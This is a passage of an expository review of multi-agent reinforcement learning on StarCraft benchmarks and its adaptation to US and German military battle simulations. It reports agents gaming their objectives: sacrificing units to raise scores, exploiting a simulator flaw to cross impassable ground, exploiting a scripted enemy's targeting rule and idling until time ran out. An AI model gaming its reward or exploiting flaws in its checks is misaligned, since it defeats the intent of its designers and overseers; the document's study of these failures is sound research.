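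A group at Peking University kept the central program active during the battle, guiding the units as they fought. Its teams of ten or more units won 60 to 82 per cent of the time, more often than teams whose units had no independence. The units must be able to receive the program's guidance, so this design suits robots in one warehouse better than drones over a front line.

### QMIX and its rule

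QMIX is a method that became a common point of comparison on SMAC. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the full account. Each agent learns a score Qₐ for every action open to it. A second network, the mixing network, combines the scores of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the return that the team can expect. QMIX puts one restriction on how it combines them:

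∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent *a*

Under this rule, when one of the five marines switches to an action with a higher score, the team's value, Q_tot, rises or stays the same. The team therefore reaches the highest available Q_tot when every marine picks its own highest-scoring action. Each marine only has to compare its own 12 actions, without considering all 248,832 joint actions or talking to the others.

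The mixing network satisfies the rule because its weights are never negative. Another network sets those weights from the full state of the map, so how much a unit's score counts can vary greatly with the situation. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each unit uses only its own scores.

An older method, VDN, adds the units' scores. Suppose two units together gain 0 if neither attacks, 1 if one does and 8 if both do. VDN can't reproduce these numbers because the second attacker adds 7 and the first only 1, but QMIX can because attacking always helps. In tests on SMAC, QMIX beat VDN, Foerster's method and agents that learned independently, by the widest margins in harder battles and those with mixed unit types.

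### Two units that learn not to attack

The rule breaks down when the best action for one unit depends on what another unit does at the same moment. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, devised a small game that shows this. The original has three unnamed actions, which become attack, hold and withdraw here:

| | Partner attacks | Partner holds | Partner withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
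| **Hold** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Withdraw** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking is the best choice if the partner also attacks and the worst if it doesn't. QMIX, however, gives each unit one score for attacking and one for holding. It must rate the action with the higher score as at least as good for the team whatever the partner does, so no set of scores can reproduce this table.

Early in training, both units choose at random. Averaged over the partner's choices, attacking is worth (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3, while holding or withdrawing is worth (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4. Attacking is the better choice only if the partner attacks more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and a partner choosing at random attacks 33 per cent of the time. Both units therefore learn not to attack, which makes attacking even worse for the other. If the partner attacks only a tenth of the time, attacking is worth −10 and holding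 is worth −1.2.

Son and colleagues trained QMIX on the game for 20,000 steps. It valued the joint attack at −8.08 instead of 8, and the combinations without an attack at about 0. Once attacking has the lowest score, the rule prevents QMIX from valuing the joint attack above a lone one. The closest fit gives all five combinations that include an attack the same value, their average of (8 − 48) / 5 = −8.

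The same behaviour appeared in a hunting game. Two hunters earned a reward for catching the prey together, but the team received a penalty if one hunter caught it alone. With four hunters and a high penalty, the hunters trained with QMIX learned to run away from the prey. Armies face a similar problem, since a crossing or an assault often succeeds only if two forces move at once.

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) blame training that gives every joint action equal importance. They argue that QMIX would undervalue the joint attack in this game even with the best possible fit and unlimited computing. The arithmetic does not support this for these numbers. A table with 8 for the joint attack and −6 everywhere else obeys the rule and has a total squared error of 288, compared with 320 for the best table in which both units score attacking lowest. QMIX probably misses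 the better fit because of where random play leads it early on. But if the reward for a joint attack is 1 instead of 8, their argument holds, and even the best possible fit leads the units not to attack.

Their remedy is to count an error in full when the estimate is too low and to count other errors only slightly. They proved that this always identifies the best joint action in an idealised setting, and the method solved a hunting task that QMIX failed. Other methods drop QMIX's restriction. On the two-unit game, QTRAN learned a value of 8.00 for the joint attack, and *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) reports 7.98 for QPLEX. Solving the small game does not guarantee success in larger ones, though. QTRAN performed poorly on SMAC because its training objective is hard to optimise there, according to the 2020 QMIX paper.

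### Learning what to tell each other

QMIX units send no messages. Other researchers let units learn what to send as well as how to act. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built a simple version called CommNet. Each of *J* agents turns its observation into a list of numbers, h. It then receives the average of the other agents' lists and uses it to update its own:

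cⱼ = (sum of hₖ over all other agents k) / (J − 1)
new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

After two such rounds, the agent chooses its action. The messages are continuous numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they mean. Because they are continuous, the training procedure can trace an error back through the receiver to the sender. If two cars collide, training changes both how one car responds to the message and what the other car sends.

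Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet at a simulated road junction, where a run fails if any two cars collide, and in a grid battle of five against five. Each agent saw only the squares next to it. These are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Network | No messages | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, failed runs | Simple | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| Junction, failed runs | With memory (LSTM) | 9.4% | 1.6% |
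| Battle, wins | Simple | 34.2% | 44.5% |
| Battle, wins | With memory (LSTM) | 44.3% | 49.5% |

Cars that could see nothing still got through the junction without a collision 90 per cent of the time by exchanging messages. The battle results are weaker, because CommNet's win rate varied by about 13 points between training runs, more than the average gain. Messages helped more reliably when each unit could see a little further, raising the win rate from 60.5 to 73 per cent.

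Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, moved to real StarCraft battles with a system called BiCNet. Its units stand in a fixed order, and information passes along the line in both directions before anyone acts. Peng and colleagues compared it with CommNet and with independent units over 100 games per battle:

| Battle | Independent | CommNet | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
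| 20 marines v 30 Zerglings | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 marines v 5 marines | 31% | 95% | 92% |
| 15 marines v 16 marines | 59% | 68% | 71% |
| 10 marines v 13 Zerglings | 52% | 44% | 64% |
| 15 Wraiths v 17 Wraiths (aircraft) | 31% | 47% | 53% |

A difference of a few percentage points over 100 games could easily be chance, but the rise in win rate from 31 to over 90 per cent in the battle of five marines is clearly too large for that. The units had learned to concentrate their fire, but a hand-written rule that made every marine attack the weakest enemy also won 90 per cent of these battles. BiCNet's units received a shared view of the battle as well as their own, so its results do not show how well messages can make up for what a unit cannot see.

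Both systems send everything to everyone at every step, which takes a lot of bandwidth. One of CommNet's variants lets agents hear only those nearby. It did at least as well as broadcasting on a harder set of junctions, where 21.1 per cent of its runs failed, compared with 22.5 per cent with broadcasting and 26.9 per cent without messages. The 2020 QMIX paper describes two extensions of QMIX from 2019 that limit communication further. One rewards messages that are short but informative. In the other, a unit uses its teammates' messages only when its best two actions have nearly equal scores, which suggests that the choice is uncertain. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to guide what agents send.

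### Battles that units could win blind

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle in SMAC. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked in *SMACv2* how much of this success required units to look at the battlefield. They trained agents that received only their own identity and the number of the current step. Such an agent cannot see enemies, so it can only learn a fixed routine, such as stepping left twice and then shooting at enemy four.

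These blind agents learned a good policy in ten of the fourteen battles. In some, such as the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, they did as well as agents with normal sight. They failed completely in the other four, including the corridor and the battle of five marines against six. A related test predicted QMIX's team value from the step number alone, with an error under 10 per cent in all but two of the battles tested.

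The blind agents could do this because SMAC starts each battle with the same units in the same places. The enemy is also simpler than the benchmark's description suggests. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight copy of the benchmark, reports that in three battles the enemy behaved identically at every difficulty level of the game's built-in AI. After a further test with the computer player removed, the paper concludes that this player had never given the enemy units an order. A script in each map orders them once to advance on a point and attack whatever they meet.

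Ellis and colleagues redesigned the benchmark so that units and starting positions change in every battle. Each unit on a Terran team, for example, has a 45 per cent chance of being a marine, 45 per cent of being a heavier infantryman and 10 per cent of being a medical aircraft. Each type also has its real sight range. Blind agents no longer learned anything useful on any map. QMIX and its main rivals won roughly half of the even battles and very few of those where 20 units faced 23.

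Random starts make a unit use what it sees, but don't necessarily require cooperation. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that policies that could see the whole battle did about as well on SMACv2 as policies with only local views. If seeing everything doesn't help, a message from a teammate can't help much either.

For this reason Ellis and colleagues also built a harder version, in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to see it. For every other unit, a random draw decides whether that enemy stays invisible for the rest of the battle. When all six units could see every enemy in range, they came close to solving some of the maps against five opponents. When only the first unit to spot an enemy could see it, they struggled to reach even modest results. Giving the other units a 50 per cent chance of seeing each enemy hardly helped. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement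 Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) goes further than SMACv2 by adding random errors to what units observe, on the original SMAC maps.

### Opponents that change

The scripted enemy remained a weakness because a team that always meets the same script learns to beat that script, much as an agent in self-play learns to beat its latest copy. SMAC-Hard, released in 2024, mixes several scripted opponents, switches between them at random and lets trained teams play the enemy side. *MARPO* (2025), which presents a newer training method, uses both SMAC-Hard and the original benchmark. It describes the original's narrow range of opponents as a cause of overfitting, which means learning the test instead of the skill.

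In *StarCraft+* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scripted enemy with other learning methods, so that a team trained by one method fights a team trained by another or by a mixture of several. They report problems with the performance, sensitivity and scaling of the established methods. *SLICR* (2026), from November, separates the enemy strategies that a team meets in training from those it meets only in the test, drawing on scripts, previously trained teams and the three highest levels of the built-in AI. This comes closer to the military question, because an enemy in a war will not reveal its tactics in advance. *HLSMAC* (2025) tests higher-level strategy instead of the control of single units. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original benchmark's harder battles against the built-in script.

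### The same units on a military network

The US Army has studied these methods for its own use. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, Fernandez, Asher and colleagues (2021) imagine robotic formations that use learned coordination to break through an enemy's long-range missiles and air defences. They concede that suitable learning methods for such a battle "have not been tested or may not yet exist". Communications are especially important in their scenario because the enemy attacks command structures with weapons and non-lethal means, while friendly special forces disrupt enemy command posts.

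In CommNet and BiCNet, every message arrives intact before any unit acts. Jamming or delay would affect the two systems differently. CommNet averages the messages, so losing one makes the average less informative. BiCNet passes information from unit to unit, so with 15 marines the last one depends on 14 handovers. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take 0.7 seconds, or about 17 frames of the game. Any orders from human commanders would have to cross the same links.

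The closest evidence on unreliable links is the hidden-enemy test by Ellis and colleagues, who conclude from it that communication would have to be fairly robust to make a difference. The evidence is indirect because their test hides an enemy for the whole battle, while a radio that loses half its messages can repeat them. QMIX avoids the problem because its units need no link during the battle, and methods that send less give an enemy less to jam. But sending less is easier than coping with an opponent who chooses which messages to block and when.

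Soldiers would also want to know what messages their machines send each other. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could partly interpret the messages between the cars at the junction. Most were close to zero, and some of the others reliably meant that a car was at a certain spot and that the other car should brake. Peng and colleagues looked for such meanings in StarCraft and found none, which they attributed to the variety of situations in the game. They could interpret the messages only in a much simpler game, where each agent had to guess the sum of everyone's numbers. Analysing messages after training has thus worked on toy problems but failed in StarCraft, the task most like a real battle. Messages in plain English would be readable, but agents also have to send them, and in Brood War Bench, a StarCraft test, helper agents run by language models failed to inform one another.

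Another difficulty is that the agents in these experiments normally train with the same partners they fight beside, whereas armies fight beside allies with different equipment and training, and replace their losses with strangers. In the two-unit game, a unit that has learned to attack gains 8 with a partner that learned the same, but loses 12 with one that learned to hold, even though each behaves just as it did in its own training. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, also from the Army Research Laboratory, argue that military AI and its human teammates have to adapt to each other. Fernandez and colleagues warn that an agent that merely acts optimally could cause "catastrophic losses" if the mission changes unexpectedly.

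Research on ad hoc teamwork studies this problem, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it did not train with. *Shapley Machine* tests a method for it on four SMAC battles, with three to ten units on the learning side. SMACv2's random teams only partly solve the problem, because they change which units fight together but the same program still trains them all.

An enemy might also send messages of its own. Hung and colleagues' scenarios for future military AI include a "man-in-the-middle" attack, in which an intruder can alter messages between sender and receiver. CommNet would be easy to mislead because each unit averages the messages it receives. In a team of five, each unit receives four messages, so one forged message with numbers ten times the usual size would outweigh the three real ones. Checking who sent a message would stop an outsider, but not an enemy who had captured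 one of the vehicles. Units could prepare for that by training against an exploiter, like those in AlphaStar's league, that learned to forge messages while they learned to discount them. Neither CommNet nor BiCNet was trained against such an opponent.

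## How the US Army turned StarCraft into a battle simulation

In its 2020 fiscal year, the US Army Research Laboratory began training a single agent to command an armoured force, with tanks, helicopters and artillery, in StarCraft II. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, describe how they built the battle and what the agent learned. They give two reasons for the project. One is the success of reinforcement learning in games, which they overstate by writing that it had beaten human world champions at both Dota 2 and StarCraft II. AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster rank and beaten two professionals, neither of them a world champion. The other is the problems with earlier military planning tools, some of which Alexander Kott, a co-author, had helped to develop.

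### Planning tools that needed constant rewriting

In the mid to late 1990s the Army paid for CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. A commander supplied a sketch of a plan with 2 to 20 main tasks. CADET then worked out the supporting tasks, routes, timings, supplies, losses and likely enemy reactions, up to 500 actions, in about 20 seconds on a laptop. An officer checked and corrected the result.

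*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports a blind test on five brigade attacks. Nine judges, most of them serving officers, graded plans from 1 to 10 without knowing which were CADET's. The researchers put spelling mistakes into some of CADET's plans to make them look human. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and those of human staffs 4.4, a difference much smaller than the disagreement among the judges. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with roughly 16 for a staff. The staff figure is an estimate by people who knew similar exercises, and the CADET figure leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch, but the gap is too large for either to matter much. CADET could not devise a good strategy, so the commander had to supply one for it to fill in.

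DARPA, the US military's research agency, went further with a programme called RAID, which began in 2004. Its software predicted what guerrillas in a city would do over the next 30 minutes and recommended countermoves. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, had commanders fight each simulated battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. The commander with RAID did better in 11 of 18 pairs. Chance alone would produce 11 or more wins about a quarter of the time, so the result is better evidence that RAID matched the staff than that it outperformed them. Both sides also knew where every unit was, whereas in a real battle knowledge of the enemy is "inevitably limited" (*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, 2015).

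DARPA also funded tools that kept recalculating aircraft routes as an air battle changed and, in the late 2000s, models that linked fighting to politics and economics. Narayanan and colleagues think all these tools had much the same weakness. They worked well once people had described the problem precisely, but each new weapon or tactic meant a long and expensive rewrite by hand. If an army bought a drone that finds targets for its artillery, programmers would have to add the drone, its routes, its effect on the timing of artillery fire and the enemy's possible responses, and then check all of it against the existing rules. Narayanan and colleagues hoped that an agent could learn such relations from simulated battles.

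Learning removes only part of this work. Nobody has to write down how to use the drone, but somebody still has to add it to the simulator with a realistic speed and range and then retrain the agent.

### Tiger Claw in the StarCraft editor

The laboratory needed a simulator that could run much faster than real time, on many computers at once, and take orders from a program. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) write in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that they found no simulator with every feature they wanted. They adapted StarCraft II, whose map editor is free and easier to learn than the Army's own simulations.

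The battle comes from a training scenario called Tiger Claw, which military experts wrote at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. Blue is the friendly side and Red the enemy, as is usual in military exercises. Blue's task force has to cross a dry riverbed, the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the Red force and seize an objective called Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. Blue has Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, Red has T-90 tanks and BMP-2M fighting vehicles, and both have artillery and aircraft.

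In the editor, the researchers chose the largest map, 256 by 256 squares, covered it with desert and drew a wadi that units could cross at only a few points. They set the scale by comparing the real distance between known landmarks with the distance on the map. For example, if two landmarks were 20 kilometres apart and 200 squares apart on the map, one square would be 100 metres, and a weapon that reaches 3 kilometres would need a range of 30 squares.

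They then copied StarCraft units that roughly resembled the real ones:

| Real unit | StarCraft II unit | What it is in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Armor | Siege tank, tank mode | A tank that can drive |
| Artillery | Siege tank, siege mode | The same tank, anchored for long-range fire |
| Mechanized infantry | Hellion | A fast buggy with a flamethrower |
| Infantry | Marine | A soldier with a rifle |
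| Mortar | Marauder | A heavily armoured soldier with grenades |
| Anti-armor | Reaper | A light soldier with a jetpack |
| Aviation | Banshee | A ground-attack aircraft |

The researchers set each copy's speed from the scenario's operation order and its weapon range from public sources. They estimated how much damage it could deal and survive, aiming to keep the battle balanced. The outcome of a battle between these tanks therefore depends partly on what the researchers thought would make an even contest. Most units also had only one weapon, whereas a real company has several kinds.

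To make the simulation look less like a game, the researchers replaced Blizzard's unit graphics with standard military map symbols. Replays in StarCraft still distracted viewers, so the researchers redrew the map to match real latitudes and longitudes and showed the battles on geographic maps in a mixed-reality display.

Blue's units did nothing, not even fire back, until the agent gave an order. The researchers either scripted Red's movements or let the game's built-in AI launch an all-out attack at any of its ten difficulty levels. They used the fog of war in only some experiments.

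### What the agent received and what it could order

At each step, the agent received 20 small images of the map and the screen, each 64 by 64 squares, showing information such as the type of unit at each spot. It also received 13 numbers, including some on resources and building queues, which matter in ordinary StarCraft but hardly mattered in this battle. A network with a memory component turned these into an order and a pair of coordinates. The possible orders were to do nothing, select a unit, select the whole army, move, patrol or attack a position.

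Later versions simplified this a great deal. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare et al., 2024) describes an agent that controls five groups: tanks, mechanized infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation. Each group can either do nothing or attack towards the centre of one of the map's nine zones. That makes ten options per group and 10⁵ combinations for the whole force, compared with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar. With so few options the agent learns faster, but it can't hold its tanks back behind a ridge or send half of them to one crossing and half to another.

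### The reward

The researchers replaced the game's scoring system with their own. Blue gained 10 points for each platoon that crossed the wadi and lost 10 if one retreated back over it. It gained 10 for each Red platoon destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own. Ignoring any discount for delay, the score of a battle is

R = 10 × (crossings − retreats) + 10 × (Red losses − Blue losses)

The formula gives the same score to very different battles:

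| Crossings | Red platoons destroyed | Blue platoons lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 + 10 − 0 = 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 20 + 60 − 50 = 30 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 + 30 − 0 = 30 |

In the top row, Blue crosses unharmed and leaves most of Red intact. In the middle row, it destroys six platoons and loses five of its own, perhaps 150 soldiers. A commander would care very much which of these happened, and the right choice might depend on what the division needs the next day. In the bottom row, Blue does not cross, so the mission fails. The formula rewards the agent equally for all three, and it gives no points for taking Lion or finishing on time.

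Goecks and colleagues noticed the first problem. Their agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the total score, and the researchers write that the penalty for losses is hard to balance against other goals. Doubling that penalty would separate the top two rows, giving them scores of 30 and −20. But an attack with two crossings, three Red losses and three Blue losses would then score −10, while an agent that stayed on its own side of the wadi and avoided battle would score 0. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards for keeping units together as teams and for following the commander's intent.

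The reward also has to change with the mission. On a second map, which represents the Army's National Training Center in California, Blue defends, so Dabholkar and colleagues kept the points for losses and dropped the points for crossing.

### How much the first results show

Narayanan and colleagues trained the agent on 8,000 simulated battles, with 20 copies playing in parallel, then tested it in 100 more. For comparison, one human player fought 10 battles, and another program gave random orders. The agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer Blue units.

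The agent clearly learned something, since it did better than random orders. The comparison with the human is much weaker evidence, because it involves one person of unstated skill and ten battles are too few to make a slight difference in score reliable. The agent had also practised thousands of times in the test scenario against the same kind of opponent. In their conclusions, Goecks and colleagues write that trained agents in this experiment could "outperform significantly" both human and doctrine-based commanders, but the agent scored only slightly better than the human.

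Their figures for training time raise another doubt. They could simulate 12,800 battles, or 8 million steps, in a day, and they write that their agents needed more than 40 million steps to do well. That is about 64,000 battles, eight times the 8,000 that supposedly produced an agent as good as a person.

Goecks and colleagues also found that an early agent had been driving armoured vehicles over impassable ground because a flaw in the simulator allowed it. They noticed only when they examined its behaviour closely after training. They point out that reinforcement learning can help to find such flaws, but the same flaw would have ruined any plan that a staff took from the agent.

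### The same battle in OpSim

In parallel, the laboratory ran Tiger Claw in OpSim, a military simulator that Cole Engineering Services made to work inside the Army's command-post software. Instead of images, the agent received data on each unit, such as its damage, fuel, ammunition and distance from its goal. It gained 1 point for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 1 for each friendly unit destroyed, with half as much for damage. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between a unit and its goal, so a unit that stayed 10 kilometres away for ten steps reduced the reward as much as the loss of a friendly unit. Unlike the StarCraft reward, this encouraged the agent to move units quickly towards their goals.

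Researchers compared the agent with a set of rules that military experts at Fort Benning had written from Army doctrine. Over 100 test battles, Blue's average losses fell from about 4 units with the rules to 0.5 with the agent, and Red's losses rose. Goecks and colleagues report a later run in which Blue's losses fell to 0.4 and Red's rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent sent only its tank and fighting-vehicle companies into battle and kept vulnerable units away from the enemy.

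This effect is much larger than the one in StarCraft, and OpSim models real equipment more closely. But no person commanded Blue in the comparison. An agent that has adapted to one scenario over 175,000 battles ought to beat general rules that were not adapted to that scenario.

Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, trained a new OpSim agent from scratch, with revised inputs and reward. It fought about a million battles in two weeks, with 100 copies running at once. After 30,000 battles it attacked with Apache helicopters, which cleared the way for ground units. After 420,000 it had learned to call for artillery fire to support its tanks. By about 950,000 it was sending a tank company along a northern route that the human plan did not use, to avoid detection and destroy Red's artillery early. In ten test runs it destroyed the whole Red force and kept most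 of its own.

Park and colleagues compare such ideas to AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players. The northern route may well have been a good idea, and a staff could check it on a map. But Red followed the same human-written plan in every battle, and one Red platoon watching the northern route might have spoiled it. The researchers had tried letting both sides learn, but each side kept changing its strategy in response to the other. This made the results hard to analyse, so they fixed Red's plan. DeepMind had faced the same problem and built its league of exploiters to deal with it.

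Blue also began with the stronger force, and the agent always knew the state of all its own units. Park and colleagues warn that a real headquarters would not always know this, and that weather, wrong estimates of the enemy and broken communications would make a real battle differ from training.

### Learning from one human battle

The laboratory's researchers trained an agent for Tiger Claw from one human game, whereas AlphaStar started from 971,000. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, they recorded a person fighting the battle and let the agent take over near the end, when only a few Red units were left. Once the agent had scored about as well as the person in at least 50 battles, they moved the starting point back by a fifth of the recording, and they repeated this until the agent fought the whole battle. They did this because an agent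 that starts at the beginning may spend most of its training on moves that lead nowhere.

Each agent trained for about 112,000 battles. Some received an image of the battlefield with its terrain, and others only a list of numbers about the units. The last column below adds up the points for casualties alone, 10 for each Red unit lost minus 10 for each Blue one:

| Commander | Blue losses | Red losses | Points for casualties |
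|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Agent with demonstration, terrain image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Agent with demonstration, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Agent without demonstration, terrain image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| Agent without demonstration, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

A single demonstration improved the agent's performance enormously when it could also see the terrain. The researchers conclude that this agent matched the human expert. Blue's losses were similar, but the agent destroyed about four fewer Red units and scored more than a quarter fewer points for casualties. Its tanks also covered nearly four times the distance that the expert's did, and its aircraft three and a half times. The reward did not penalize fuel use, so the agent had no reason to save fuel.

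The table also casts doubt on whether ordinary reinforcement learning had mastered Tiger Claw in 8,000 battles in 2021. The agent in that experiment reportedly lost fewer Blue units than a human player. In the later experiment, agents that learned without a demonstration had fourteen times as much training, yet lost four to five times as many Blue units as the human. These results still raise doubts even though the inputs and possible orders had changed and the human player may have been better.

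The method can also get stuck. If the agent never reaches the required score at one point in the recording, it never moves on to the next.

### Doctrine as a guide

Another way to help an agent is to give it Army doctrine, the written guidance on how to carry out an attack or a defence. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, using a small SMAC map with eight marines on each side and two hills between them. The doctrine was an envelopment, in which one group attacks from the front to hold the enemy's attention while another goes round the side.

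The researchers trained ten teams with each method. Without doctrine, seven teams won every battle and three learned to do nothing and let the time run out, for an average win rate of 70 per cent. Three other methods used doctrine. In the first, the marines started in the two separate positions that an envelopment requires, and Red learned of both groups as soon as either one set off a sensor. All ten teams won every battle. In the second, Red learned only of the group that had set off the sensor, and the average win rate was 91 per cent. The third added scripted movements towards the enemy, and the average was 92.5 per cent.

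The teams that began in two groups learned to lure the enemy forward with one group and ambush it with the other. The best team without doctrine won by exploiting the enemy program, which attacked units in the order they set off a sensor. The team's marines stepped forward, retreated and fired while the enemy chased whichever marine had set off the sensor first.

Basak and colleagues take this as evidence for doctrine, but the teams with doctrine also started from better places on the map. Teams given only the starting positions did at least as well as teams that also had scripted movement, so where the marines started may explain much of the advantage.

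Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, in *Doctrine Informed Maneuver in a Large Starcraft2 Environment*, later moved to the full Tiger Claw map, with 16 units on each side. They write that learning algorithms "fail to learn any useful strategy" there, and they tested fixed rules instead. Ordering every unit to attack the nearest enemy worked badly. Under the best rule, Blue's helicopters attacked Red's helicopters and then its artillery, while Blue's ground units attacked tanks and mechanized infantry. This rule won as often as one that gave every unit the same priorities, and it lost fewer Blue units.

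Results on Tiger Claw are hard to compare. Basak and colleagues gave both sides equal numbers, although the doctrinal ratio is three attackers to each defender. Park and colleagues gave Blue the advantage. The inputs, orders and opponents also differed between papers.

### The Navy's BetaStar

The US Navy had tried something more ambitious with far less computing power. In the summer of 2019, two researchers and four interns at the Naval Research Laboratory set out to rebuild AlphaStar from DeepMind's blog post, before the *Nature* paper appeared. In *BETASTAR*, Smith, Harrison and colleagues (2020) hoped the work would lead to a skilled opponent for Navy training in the Next Generation Threat System, a simulator that pilots use.

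The researchers never reached a full game because they lacked the computers. They worked instead on DeepMind's small practice games and tried to speed up learning with more frequent rewards. This worked well for the simplest task, walking a marine to a marker. A reward based on how much closer the marine had come each second cut training from 600 to 1,000 rounds down to about 65.

Building marines proved harder. The team gave 1 point for a worker, 2 for a supply depot, 4 for a barracks and 8 for a marine, and the agent began to hoard minerals. The team then took points away whenever the agent held too many. An agent that started training under this penalty kept collecting minerals anyway, but one that had already trained on the earlier rewards improved once the penalty was added. On the original task, where only marines earned points, it built about 10 per round, compared with 6 for DeepMind's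 best agent of 2017 and 138 for DeepMind's human tester.

One intern also designed a military scenario in which one side uses aircraft, a slow patrol ship and brief satellite views to catch fast smugglers at sea. Smugglers earn more for reaching the shore than for dropping their cargo halfway. The report lists training agents for this scenario as future work.

### From artificial commander to shared test map

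According to its title, the Army's initiative ran from fiscal year 2020 to 2023. Narayanan and colleagues had set a goal of AI systems that would help plan and direct operations at high speed by 2035. In 2022, Park and colleagues proposed a nearer-term step, giving the agents live data from the Army's command software.

The later papers stayed in simulation. In 2024 Dabholkar and colleagues found that small changes to a trained agent's inputs could make it lose, and *COA-GPT* (2024) reused the Tiger Claw map to test plans that a language model had written. The most recent dated use of the scenario appears to be in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (November 2024), which includes a small version with five Blue units against six Red. Going by this published work, the project has left researchers in 2026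 a scenario for testing other methods, and there is no sign that the artificial commander was ever used outside the simulator.

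## Game-trained commanders in purpose-built military simulators

While the US Army was adapting StarCraft to simulate a battlefield, the German Army and Airbus built a new simulator for AlphaStar's way of learning. Their starting point was that staffs often compare plans in combat simulations with both sides scripted. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2022) points out that a scripted enemy seldom behaves as a real one would be expected to, so the simulation rarely produces a surprise. An enemy that has learned to fight might surprise the staff more often.

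The methods developed for StarCraft suited military researchers better than the game itself. AlphaStar won some of its battles by controlling individual Stalkers, but a battalion commander does not control individual tanks. Möbius and colleagues wanted "a strategy that could be transferred to real life" rather than the best strategy within a simulation. Such a strategy is easier to look for in a simulator that models real types of vehicles, weapons and sensors and leaves out mining for minerals.

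### ReLeGSim's first commander

The simulator, ReLeGSim, comes from a study for the German armed forces in 2020 and 2021. Stefan Göricke, one of the officers who later worked on it, had already written a thesis with a US Marine captain on learned combat behaviour (Cannon and Goericke, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*).

In ReLeGSim, one agent commands a battalion of up to ten companies, usually eight with tanks and two for reconnaissance. The attacker has to take a given area, and the defender has to hold it until time runs out. Both can lay minefields and call for artillery, helicopters or aircraft. This support can take 15 minutes to have any effect, so the agent has to request it well in advance. Fog of war applies. After the agent gives its orders, the simulation runs for a while before the agent can give new ones.

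The Tiger Claw agents always fought over the same riverbed, but ReLeGSim varies the terrain, so agents can't memorise one good route. It generates terrain at random or builds it from OpenStreetMap and elevation data, and labels each square as forest, road, water and so on. The simulator runs more than 600 times faster than real time.

The network is a simplified AlphaStar, with the same kind of memory and a value estimate that also uses the enemy's information during training. Its input is a table of units and a coloured map. Because the developers were working with the military, they could train only on a private cluster of ordinary commercial hardware, so they kept the network small. They cut the part that processes the map from about two million parameters to about 47,000.

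The training method was a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which stops one batch of results from changing the policy too much. It compares an action's new probability with its old one, r = π_new(a) / π_old(a), and credits the change with

min( r × A, clip(r) × A )

where A is how much better the result was than the value estimate, and clip typically holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an attack went better than expected, the method gains by raising its probability from 10 to 12 per cent, but gains nothing more in that round by raising it to 15.

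In this first version the agent moved companies directly and had about 58,000 possible actions at each step, far fewer than AlphaStar's 10²⁶ but still a lot to explore by trial and error. If ten of those actions were useful at some moment, an agent choosing at random would pick one of them about once in 5,800 tries. AlphaStar had dealt with this problem by copying human games, but nobody had recorded people playing ReLeGSim, so the developers generated games with scripted players. Copying these helped at first, but the agent then kept repeating the scripts' behaviour and stopped exploring. The developers abandoned imitation and trained the agent on easy battles first, then on harder ones.

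Doll, Brendecke and colleagues presented the project at a NATO symposium in 2021, in the paper *From the Game Map to the Battlefield*. The agent had found flanking moves that its developers did not expect, but an officer who used basic tactics usually beat it. The developers said the opponent it had trained against was too weak. Möbius and colleagues later showed how flanking moves develop during training. Their half-trained agent attacked mostly head-on, while the fully trained one went around to the north or south and won more often.

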